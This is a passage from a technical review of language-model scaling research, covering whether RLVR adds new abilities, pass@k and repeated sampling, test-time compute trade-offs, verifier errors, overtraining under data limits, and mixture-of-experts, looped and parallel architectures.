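A small number of worked solutions may be enough to make new problems learnable. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, then continued with RLVR. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the method combines RLVR with a teacher's solutions, the result is only weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover alone.

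Studies of models' internal workings also conflict. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that are linked to reasoning and appear only during RLVR.

Yue and colleagues' finding has held up for common training recipes in mathematics, but later results are evidence against treating the base model as a fixed upper limit. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. If training makes the problem easy for the model, researchers could disagree about whether it gained a new ability or became reliable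 at something it could already do on rare occasions.

### What new mathematical results add

AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. No training text contained those proofs, so the systems can produce correct reasoning that no person had written down. The results do not show how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, because the systems also relied on pre-training, on extensive computation while working on the problems, and sometimes on human guidance. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

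The proofs show why making existing abilities more reliable can matter so much. Suppose a proof needs 500 correct steps in a row, and the model cannot recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10^23, too low for any feasible number of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99 percent, the chance becomes about 1 in 150. The model can then prove something it could not feasibly prove before, even if it has learned no new kind of step.

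RLVR could not produce that improvement by starting with the 500-step problem, because every attempt would fail. The model would first need to train on shorter problems that it sometimes solves, so a developer who relies on this kind of improvement needs tasks at many levels of difficulty.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

One way around the shortage of tasks is to turn ordinary documents into tasks. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reads part of a document, writes reasoning and then predicts the next token. It receives a reward if the prediction matches the token that follows in the document. The document supplies the answer, so nobody has to write problems or build a special checker.

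To complete the sentence "The train left at 2:40 and arrived 95 minutes later, at 4:", an ordinary model has to predict "15" in a single pass through its network. With reinforcement pre-training, the model can work out the arrival time first, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right number.

This lets a developer spend far more compute on each token of text. Suppose the model makes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each for one prediction. Generating the attempts takes about 16,000N operations and training on them takes 48,000N. The total is nearly 11,000 times the usual 6N per token. At that rate, training on 1 billion tokens would take as much compute as ordinary pre-training on more than 10 trillion.

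Much of that compute could be wasted. Many tokens are so predictable that every attempt would succeed, and others, such as the name of a new character in a story, are impossible to work out. With a method like GRPO, the model would learn nothing from either kind, so a developer would need to select the tokens where reasoning improves the prediction. *RLP* (2025) describes a related method that also rewards reasoning before prediction on any kind of text but needs no separate verifier.

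## Using more compute when the model answers

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question. This is called test-time compute. It requires no extra training text, but it takes extra processing power every time someone uses the model. Generating an answer 30 times as long takes roughly 30 times as much compute, as does generating 30 separate answers of the original length.

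### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

The most familiar method is longer reasoning, which models learn mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again.

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times from scratch. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. A test, a vote or a scoring model then selects one answer.

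Guided search scores solutions before they are complete. In beam search, for example, a program might generate 16 possible first steps, keep the four that a scoring model rates highest, and generate four continuations of each. It repeats this until it has 16 complete solutions.

Longer reasoning can reach a given accuracy with fewer tokens than voting among separate attempts, but the model has to write those tokens one after another, while separate attempts can run at the same time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

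### How success grows with the number of attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p = 1 percent) and the model makes 100 attempts (k = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent takes 459 attempts.

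Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, usually grows more slowly than this because some problems are much harder than others. The table compares two invented sets. In the uniform set, p is 1 percent for every problem. In the mixed set, p is 9.1 percent for a tenth of the problems and 0.1 percent for the rest, so the average is also 1 percent.

| Attempts per problem | Uniform set | Mixed set |
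|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 66.9% |

After 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easier problems in the mixed set but few of the harder ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average success rate in the pass@k formula always overestimates pass@k when success rates vary across problems and k is greater than one.

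Real problem sets contain many levels of difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined 128 mathematics problems and found that the formula described each one well, while the average over the whole set followed a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a/k^b

They showed that this happens when enough problems have success rates close to zero, and that the number of such problems determines b. Once a model has solved most of the set, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts then only halves that share.

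More attempts do not help if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is effectively zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models from the older Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any.

### Recognizing a correct answer

Generating a correct answer among many attempts is of little use unless the user can tell which one it is. Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests that can check each attempt. A model from DeepSeek solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set and solved 29.6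 percent, while one attempt per problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24 percent.

The results were very different for mathematics problems with no automatic check. Increasing the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the share for which the best selection method, using voting or a scoring model, chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

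Voting stops helping because it returns the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With enough attempts, the wrong answer almost always wins the vote, so voting does worse than a single attempt. If the correct answer were the most common one, voting would almost always find it. Bay and Yearick conclude that the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, and that the vote generally settles within a few dozen attempts.

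Even occasional mistakes by the checker also limit the benefit of generating more attempts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these along with 5 percent of the wrong ones. Only 17 percent of the 595 accepted answers are then correct, and generating more attempts does not change that percentage. For 90 percent of the accepted answers to be correct, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 900. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites work by Stroebl and colleagues showing that such errors limit the gains from resampling. Checking each answer again doesn't necessarily solve the problem, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which accounts for the correlation between a checker's errors on repeated checks.

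Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same solution. In a set of programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### A larger model or more compute per answer

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked when it is better to use extra compute on each answer than on a larger model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics and grouped the problems by how often the model solved them.

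Beam search worked well with a small budget but often did worse than repeated sampling with a large one. Longer searches, especially on easy problems, found more solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring model, such as solutions padded with repetitive steps or only one or two steps long. The researchers also trained a model to revise its own answers. Revision worked best on easy problems, where a first attempt was likely to need only small corrections. However, unless another method selected the best version, the model turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones.

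Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty worked as well as ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. This saving excludes the 2,048 attempts per problem used to judge difficulty.

They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. Multiplying the number of parameters by M makes training M times as expensive, and each generated token as well. If the developer keeps the smaller model instead, it can generate

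M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens generated in use)

times as many tokens per answer for the same total compute. With M = 14, this gives:

| Tokens generated in use, per training token | Tokens per answer for the smaller model, relative to the larger |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as many |
| 0.79 | 63 times as many |
| 22 | 16 times as many |

The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when use was light, while the larger model did better on hard problems and under heavy use. Extra test-time compute hardly helped on the hardest fifth of problems.

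The comparison assumes that the larger model trains on the same amount of text, so it also applies to a developer who has run out of new text. That developer can use additional compute to train a larger model or to generate longer answers. The better choice depends on whether the existing model already solves the relevant problems some of the time.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best models in different ranges of training compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million tokens, or about 14 times as many (Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times). Models with more training also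 scored higher at every token budget, and scores eventually leveled off as the budget grew, so test-time compute could replace only part of the training.

How much training compute a model can replace by using more compute when it answers varies by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's, but on a test of tool use, the smaller model's score rose more.

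### Measurements with 2026 models

Current models can use far more compute than the 2024 experiments allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models released up to April 2026 on seven benchmarks. Each attempt was allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens. When an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit an answer, keep working and submit another.

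Scores on software, mathematics and cybersecurity tasks often kept rising as token budgets grew well beyond what published tests normally allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), which summarizes this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering performance by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

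Newer models benefited more from a larger token budget. AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, so estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the budget used.

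Some of the gains depended on outside feedback. In the cybersecurity tests and one version of the other tests, the software told the model whether each submission was correct, which most users cannot do. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on a software engineering benchmark. With feedback and up to 999 submissions, a score on the expert questions is closer to pass@k than to the accuracy of a single answer. Scores without feedback are a better guide to ordinary use, and they also improved with repeated submissions.

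Separate attempts helped most on questions the model could answer without tools or a working environment, and least on tasks such as programming, where one long attempt lets the model build on its earlier work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

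Combining models could also help. *The Capability Frontier* compares 21 models on 16 benchmarks and estimates that using the best model and the best attempt for each question would cut errors by 82 percent, at the same cost as the leading single model. In practice, a user would need a reliable way to make those choices.

### Planning training and test-time compute together

If a developer knows in advance that a model will make many attempts at each problem, the best model to train may change. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, look for the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k that give the best result under two limits:

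6ND ≤ training budget

2Nk ≤ test-time budget

The test-time budget is the total number of operations used to generate answers across all attempts, at about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. On the same budget, a model half as large can make twice as many attempts, but each is less likely to succeed.

They predict the result in two ways. One extends the Chinchilla law to the loss on a particular task by adding a term for the number of attempts:

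L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here the loss is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct. The other method predicts pass@k directly. It uses the Chinchilla law to estimate the loss on the task, then converts that loss into a distribution of success rates across questions. It then applies the repeated-sampling formula to that distribution, which avoids the overestimate from using only the average.

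Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The results below are for a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations and a test-time budget of 2 × 10^9 operations per token, with model sizes in parentheses.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model chosen by the Chinchilla approach |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
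| Science questions with a passage (SciQ) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| Science facts and common sense (OpenBookQA) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.30% (901 million) |
| Elementary science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
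| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The smaller, overtrained model scored highest on every task. With this budget, a model with 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts, while one with 455 million gets about two. Many of the scores are low because the model has to produce the exact answer instead of choosing from a list.

To test their laws, the researchers fitted them only to 85 conventional models and predicted the results of 21 overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8 percent for the first method and 8.4 percent for the second, and both methods somewhat overestimated performance. The conclusion also held after further training on three of the tasks. On SciQ, for example, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8 percent after training on the answers, compared with 57.6 percent for a conventional model with 347 million. The best amount of overtraining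 was slightly lower after this training, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to adapt.

These results assume a perfect checker, so the benefit would apply in practice only to tasks such as programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For a task such as completing a passage, a program that could recognize the right word could also supply it. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times larger. Ruiloba Portilla also cites evidence that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, which would limit how far developers can shrink them.

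### More attempts can require more training text

Designing a model to make many attempts at each problem can greatly increase the text needed for training, because a smaller model trains on more tokens with the same compute. In the LAMBADA comparison, the conventional model was trained on about 9 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 115 billion.

A frontier developer would not have enough data to follow this advice very far. For Nesov's run of 4 × 10^27 operations, overtraining by a factor of 100 would raise the requirement from 115 trillion tokens to about 1,150 trillion, almost four times the effective stock of 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates. To use all of its compute on that stock, the run would need a model with at least 2.2 trillion active parameters.

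The joint laws limit compute but not text. A developer short of text could still train a small model and use the leftover training compute to generate answers. The developer could also repeat the text, since Chai and Xiong found that text can be repeated more often when there is more of it per parameter. It is not yet known how well a model trained on repeated text would perform with repeated sampling.

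Developers are already moving toward smaller models trained on more text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 percent a year relative to the size the Chinchilla law recommends for their compute.

### Paying for every answer

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later uses, while test-time compute adds to the cost of each answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. At a billion answers a day, answering would use as much compute in 45 days as training did, or in a day and a half if reasoning made each answer 30 times as long. But generating even a billion tokens to solve a single valuable problem would take only about 1/45,000 as much compute as training.

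In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord argued that the extra compute used each time a model answers accounted for most of the improvement in early reasoning models. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used and measured how far the older model fell below that trend, which gave the improvement at equal test-time compute. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

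| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg tested the newer model with its reasoning mode turned off and attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. Ord replied that even with reasoning mode off, the model wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's.

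The evidence covers one pair of models and three benchmarks, and Ord acknowledges that the trend for the practice AIME problems cannot stay straight as scores approach zero or 100 percent. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed more than the split suggests, because it taught the newer model to use long reasoning well. The older model might not have gained much from a larger token budget. In these results, users still received most of the benefit only by paying for more tokens.

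In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord argues that the usual charts make the returns to inference compute look better than they are. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Repeated sampling produces similar lines over much of its range, so Ord argues that OpenAI's chart for o1 gives little evidence that longer reasoning is more efficient than brute force.

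*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes the broader conclusion that recent progress depends on ever more expensive answers. It argues that total compute rises partly because models now complete longer tasks. A person also charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, so the useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of the human cost. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the compute, that fraction stays the same. The essay uses invented data, but later measurements support part of its argument. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a software or cybersecurity task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need.

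That argument doesn't explain Ord's results, because the answers on his benchmarks got longer but the questions did not. Both accounts could be correct. Longer reasoning may have driven the early gains on fixed questions, and longer tasks may explain much of the later growth in compute.

Falling prices also offset the cost. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 50 for other tests. The estimates vary widely, and Ruiloba Portilla's weighted average is 27 when it excludes the scores most affected by o1's unusually high cost. Even that rate would cancel a 30-fold increase in tokens in about a year. But part of the decline comes from smaller, overtrained models, so this saving also depends on having enough training text.

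### Training good answers back into the model

A developer can do some of the search in advance by training the model on its own checked answers. Snell and colleagues proposed repeating this process, so that each improved model produces the training data for the next. Ruiloba Portilla compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which used search to find better moves than its neural network produced alone, then trained the network to predict them.

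Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1 percent of the time, so the developer needs 100 attempts on average to get one correct solution. If training on such solutions raises the success rate to 10 percent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one correct solution, slightly better than 100 attempts gave before. Each later user then needs about a tenth as much compute for the same result.

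This kind of synthetic data has the same weaknesses as repeated sampling. Problems that the model never solves produce no examples, and wrong answers that the checker accepts enter the training set. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the process is getting cheaper, but public data do not show how much leading developers rely on it. Even where it works, users may spend the savings on harder problems that again need long reasoning, so the cost per use may not fall.

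## Architectures that add capacity or computation without adding data

In a dense model, the number of parameters largely determines both the compute per token and the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Several newer designs weaken these links, some by storing many parameters but using only a few for each token, and others by running the same parameters several times. A developer who is short of text needs to know whether a design reaches a given loss with less unique data, but most published results measure savings in compute or memory on fresh text.

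The scaling laws for these designs usually keep the Chinchilla data term, B/D^β, and change the term for model size. Under such a law, a better architecture brings the loss closer to the minimum set by a fixed amount of text but cannot lower that minimum. This limit is built into the formula as an assumption, and training runs that see each token only once do not test it well. Experiments with repeated text are more informative, but there are few.

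### How a mixture of experts works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them.

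The router gives every expert a score for the current token, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its weight. Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two per token. If the two highest scores are 0.5 and 0.3, the router can rescale them to sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The other six experts do not run on this token, although the model still has to store them.

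Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, counter this by adjusting a small bonus for each expert after every training step, raising it for experts that received too few tokens. The bonus affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get.

### Sparser models save compute but want more text

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained MoE models with up to 98 percent of their experts inactive, using between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 operations. They fitted this law:

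L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

At every compute budget, the best sparse model, which leaves some of its experts inactive for each token, had a lower loss than the best dense model. The sparse model had more parameters in total but used fewer per token, which left compute for training on more tokens.

Nesov read the sixfold increase in tokens per active parameter, for models that use one expert in 32, from a graph in this study, along with a threefold increase for one expert in eight. Abnar and colleagues do not state either figure, and their fitted law gives smaller increases. The table shows the law's results for a budget of 10^20 operations, treating the active share of parameters as 1 − S. This is approximate because the attention parameters are always active.

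| Share of experts active | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 billion | 0.64 billion | 26 billion | 41 | 2.59 |
| 1 in 8 | 3.3 billion | 0.41 billion | 41 billion | 100 | 2.38 |
| 1 in 32 | 11 billion | 0.35 billion | 47 billion | 135 | 2.29 |

The ratios in the table are about 2.4 and 3.3 times the dense one. At 10^21 operations, the second multiple falls to about 2.1. Using 3.3 instead of 6 would lower Nesov's estimate for a 2026 training run from 400 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion. But the law can't be used to determine the right multiple at that scale, because extending it to 4 × 10^27 operations implies training a dense model on only about one token for every ten parameters, which no other evidence supports. The law also fit much worse on the sparsest models, which the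 researchers had held out when fitting it.

Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, found the same trends in models with up to 79 billion total parameters, again with a single pass over the text. In their runs, hardware limited sparsity. Very sparse models need a lot of memory, and the chips spend more time exchanging data, so a cluster completes less useful training in the same number of days. For one small cluster, they predicted that a somewhat less sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 nats lower than the model that looked best by operation count alone. Their training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that comparing designs by hardware use instead of operations can reverse their ranking.

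These are savings in compute. The text used in training was not scarce, and a developer who follows the law uses more of it.

### Mixtures of experts on repeated text

In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models on limited text. The models had 80 million, 200 million or 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion parameters in total. Each model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter, but the researchers varied how much of that text was unique and how many times it was repeated.

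With up to 16 passes over the text, the MoE models had lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters. By 32 passes, the dense models had lower loss. Repetition began to noticeably degrade the MoE models at four passes and the dense models at about eight. The same pattern appeared with web pages, computer code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

When text is repeated only a few times, a sparser model therefore does better than a denser one with the same compute and unique text, because its extra parameters let it learn more from each pass. The advantage shrinks as text becomes scarcer, and a developer with spare compute could instead get more capacity from a larger dense model. Nesov's hypothetical run with 14 passes is just below the point where the advantage reverses, but the larger and sparser models in these experiments overfitted after fewer passes.

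A model's total parameter count, not its active parameter count, seems to determine how quickly it overfits. Repetition affected dense models with 200 million parameters about as strongly as MoE models with 80 million active parameters and 158 million to 244 million total parameters. This suggests that the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, which grows with model size, should use the total count. For an MoE model that stores eight times as many parameters as it uses, the simple version of the penalty would then be eight times as large as it would be with the active count.

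However, when Jha and colleagues gave their smallest models four times as much text per parameter, the harm from a given number of passes hardly changed, whereas the penalty formula predicts that it should fall to a quarter. Chai and Xiong, by contrast, found that extra text per parameter makes models more tolerant of repetition.

Routing may partly explain the overfitting. In the smallest models, 60 percent of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next after a tenth of training, and more than 95 percent did by the end. With four of 64 experts active for each token, the average expert processes a sixteenth of the text, and mostly the same sixteenth on every pass. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the routing more flexible. The main problem may therefore be what the experts learn from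 their share of the text.

With strong dropout or similar methods, MoE models outperformed dense ones even after 64 passes over the data, though no method matched training on entirely unique text. Weight decay made no measurable difference, but the researchers only tried values up to 0.4. Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 worked best for dense models, so a much higher value might still help.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares dense and MoE models that have the same total parameters, training compute and unique data. The MoE model uses less compute per token, so it can make more passes over the same text. With 65 billion to 114 billion unique tokens, the MoE models still outperformed the dense ones, and repeating the text was only slightly worse than using new text. For models with 7 billion parameters, however, more than two passes consistently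 made results worse.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through the same layers several times before making a prediction. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design with three parts. A prelude turns the text into an internal representation, a recurrent block refines it over several passes, and a coda turns the result into a prediction. If the prelude and coda have two layers each and the recurrent block has four layers and runs four times, a token passes through 20 layers, but the model stores only eight. The extra computation happens inside the network, whereas a reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text.

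In 2025, Huginn (Geiping et al.) and Ouro (Zhu et al.) brought looped models to a larger scale. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) reports that these models reached about 3 billion parameters and trillions of training tokens, and often matched much larger dense models. Each loop also added to the compute needed for training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that the dense models compared with Ouro had trained on different data, which makes the benefit of looping hard to isolate. In its own test, a looped version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B beat the ordinary version on most benchmarks after both trained further on the same data.

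Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a loop is worth by comparing models that run the same number of layers but store different numbers of them. Their law is

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number in the loop, and r is the number of loops. Running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks if φ were 1, and no better than running it once if φ were 0. The fitted value was 0.46, so running a block four times is about as good as having 1.9 separate blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

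At equal compute, the models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary models. In a larger pair, each trained on 47 billion tokens, the difference was 0.061 nats. On fresh text, looping therefore saves memory but leads to a higher loss.

Looping looks better when memory is the limit. Prairie and colleagues gave looped and ordinary models the same number of parameters and the same text, and let the looped models use more compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, looping lowered perplexity from 11.95 to 11.42, a drop in loss of about 0.045 nats. For a fixed model size, they found that the best number of loops grows with compute as C^0.40 and the best amount of text as C^0.78. A thousandfold increase in compute would require 16 times as many loops and about 220 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, under which the model also grows, would require only 32 times as much text.

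Extra loops also bring diminishing returns. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replace the power of r with a gain that has a limit:

N_eff = N + κ₁N_loop(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N_eff is the size of an ordinary model that would do equally well, N_loop is the number of parameters in the loop, and R is the number of loops. The gain cannot exceed κ₁N_loop, however many times the model runs the block. The researchers fitted the laws to runs with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16. The typical error was 0.009 for this formula and 0.031 for the power law.

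Combining loops with experts raises the limit, because the router can choose different experts on each pass. Meta's looped MoE model, with 1.3 billion total parameters, was trained on more than a trillion tokens and matched an ordinary MoE model with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks, at equal training compute. The looped model needs less than half the memory for parameters, but the result does not show that it needs less training text.

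### Does looping save text?

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that looped models can reach a given loss with fewer training tokens. Models with two loops, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, needed less compute for a given loss than ordinary models trained on 160. With four loops, the gain per operation was smaller. These were overtrained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and a small model trained on so much text is limited mainly by its size. A larger ordinary model would also have needed fewer tokens, so the result may not apply to developers who can already train one.

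Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 1 to 12 loops for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens. On fresh text, the best number of loops had stayed between one and two at every budget. On repeated text, it rose from 1.4 at the smallest budget to 6.7 at the largest, where looping lowered the loss by 0.11.

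The best of the larger ordinary models, with weight decay tuned for each size, reached a loss of 3.40. Looped models matched it with 2.2 times less compute. A version that ran as many layers as the looped model but gave each pass its own parameters did no better than the ordinary model. The best weight decay depended on how many parameters a model stored and hardly at all on how often it ran them. Both results suggest that looping adds computation without adding much capacity to memorize the text, which would explain why it becomes more useful when text repeats.

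The factor of 2.2 is a saving in compute. The lower loss from the same 100 million tokens suggests that looping can also extract more from scarce text. But the researchers used only one amount of text, so they did not measure how many tokens looping replaces. They also did not compare looping with ensembles.

The largest model in that paper, with 7.4 billion parameters, wasn't looped. It started with fewer layers and gained copies of some of them partway through training, and each copy then learned separately. On fresh text, this method matched a standard model's loss with an estimated 1.8 times less compute, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues project 2.7 times less at 10^25 operations. The method worked best with 7 to 8 tokens per stored parameter, compared with 5 for a standard model, so it doesn't help with a shortage of text.

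### Running several copies of the input

Parallel scaling makes several copies of an input, alters each with a small learned transformation, and runs them through the same model at the same time. The model combines the results into one prediction. The number of parameters barely changes, but eight copies take roughly eight times as much computation per token.

*Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) starts from the assumption that each copy alone follows the Chinchilla law. If the copies made independent errors, combining P of them would divide the model-size penalty, A/N^α, by P. That would be equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by P^(1/α), or about seven for two copies if α is 0.35. Copies that pass through the same parameters make similar errors, however, so the real gain is much smaller. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the penalty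 by

(1 + (P − 1)ρ)/P

With a correlation of 0.9, eight copies would reduce the penalty by only about 9 percent. In practice, the gain grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from four copies to eight therefore helps about as much as going from one to two, but requires four times as much extra compute.

Parallel scaling resembles the ensembles that reduced the need for text in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but the members of an ensemble train separately, while the copies in parallel scaling share all their main parameters. The copies can therefore differ less from one another, so the ensemble results are not evidence that parallel scaling also reduces the need for text. The law represents the benefit of parallel scaling as extra parameters and leaves the data term unchanged.

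### Adding a lookup memory

A lookup memory is a large table of learned vectors inside the model. The most recent tokens determine which entries the model reads, so it can retrieve stored information about a familiar phrase directly instead of reconstructing it over several layers. Reading a few entries takes very little computation, even if the table is huge.

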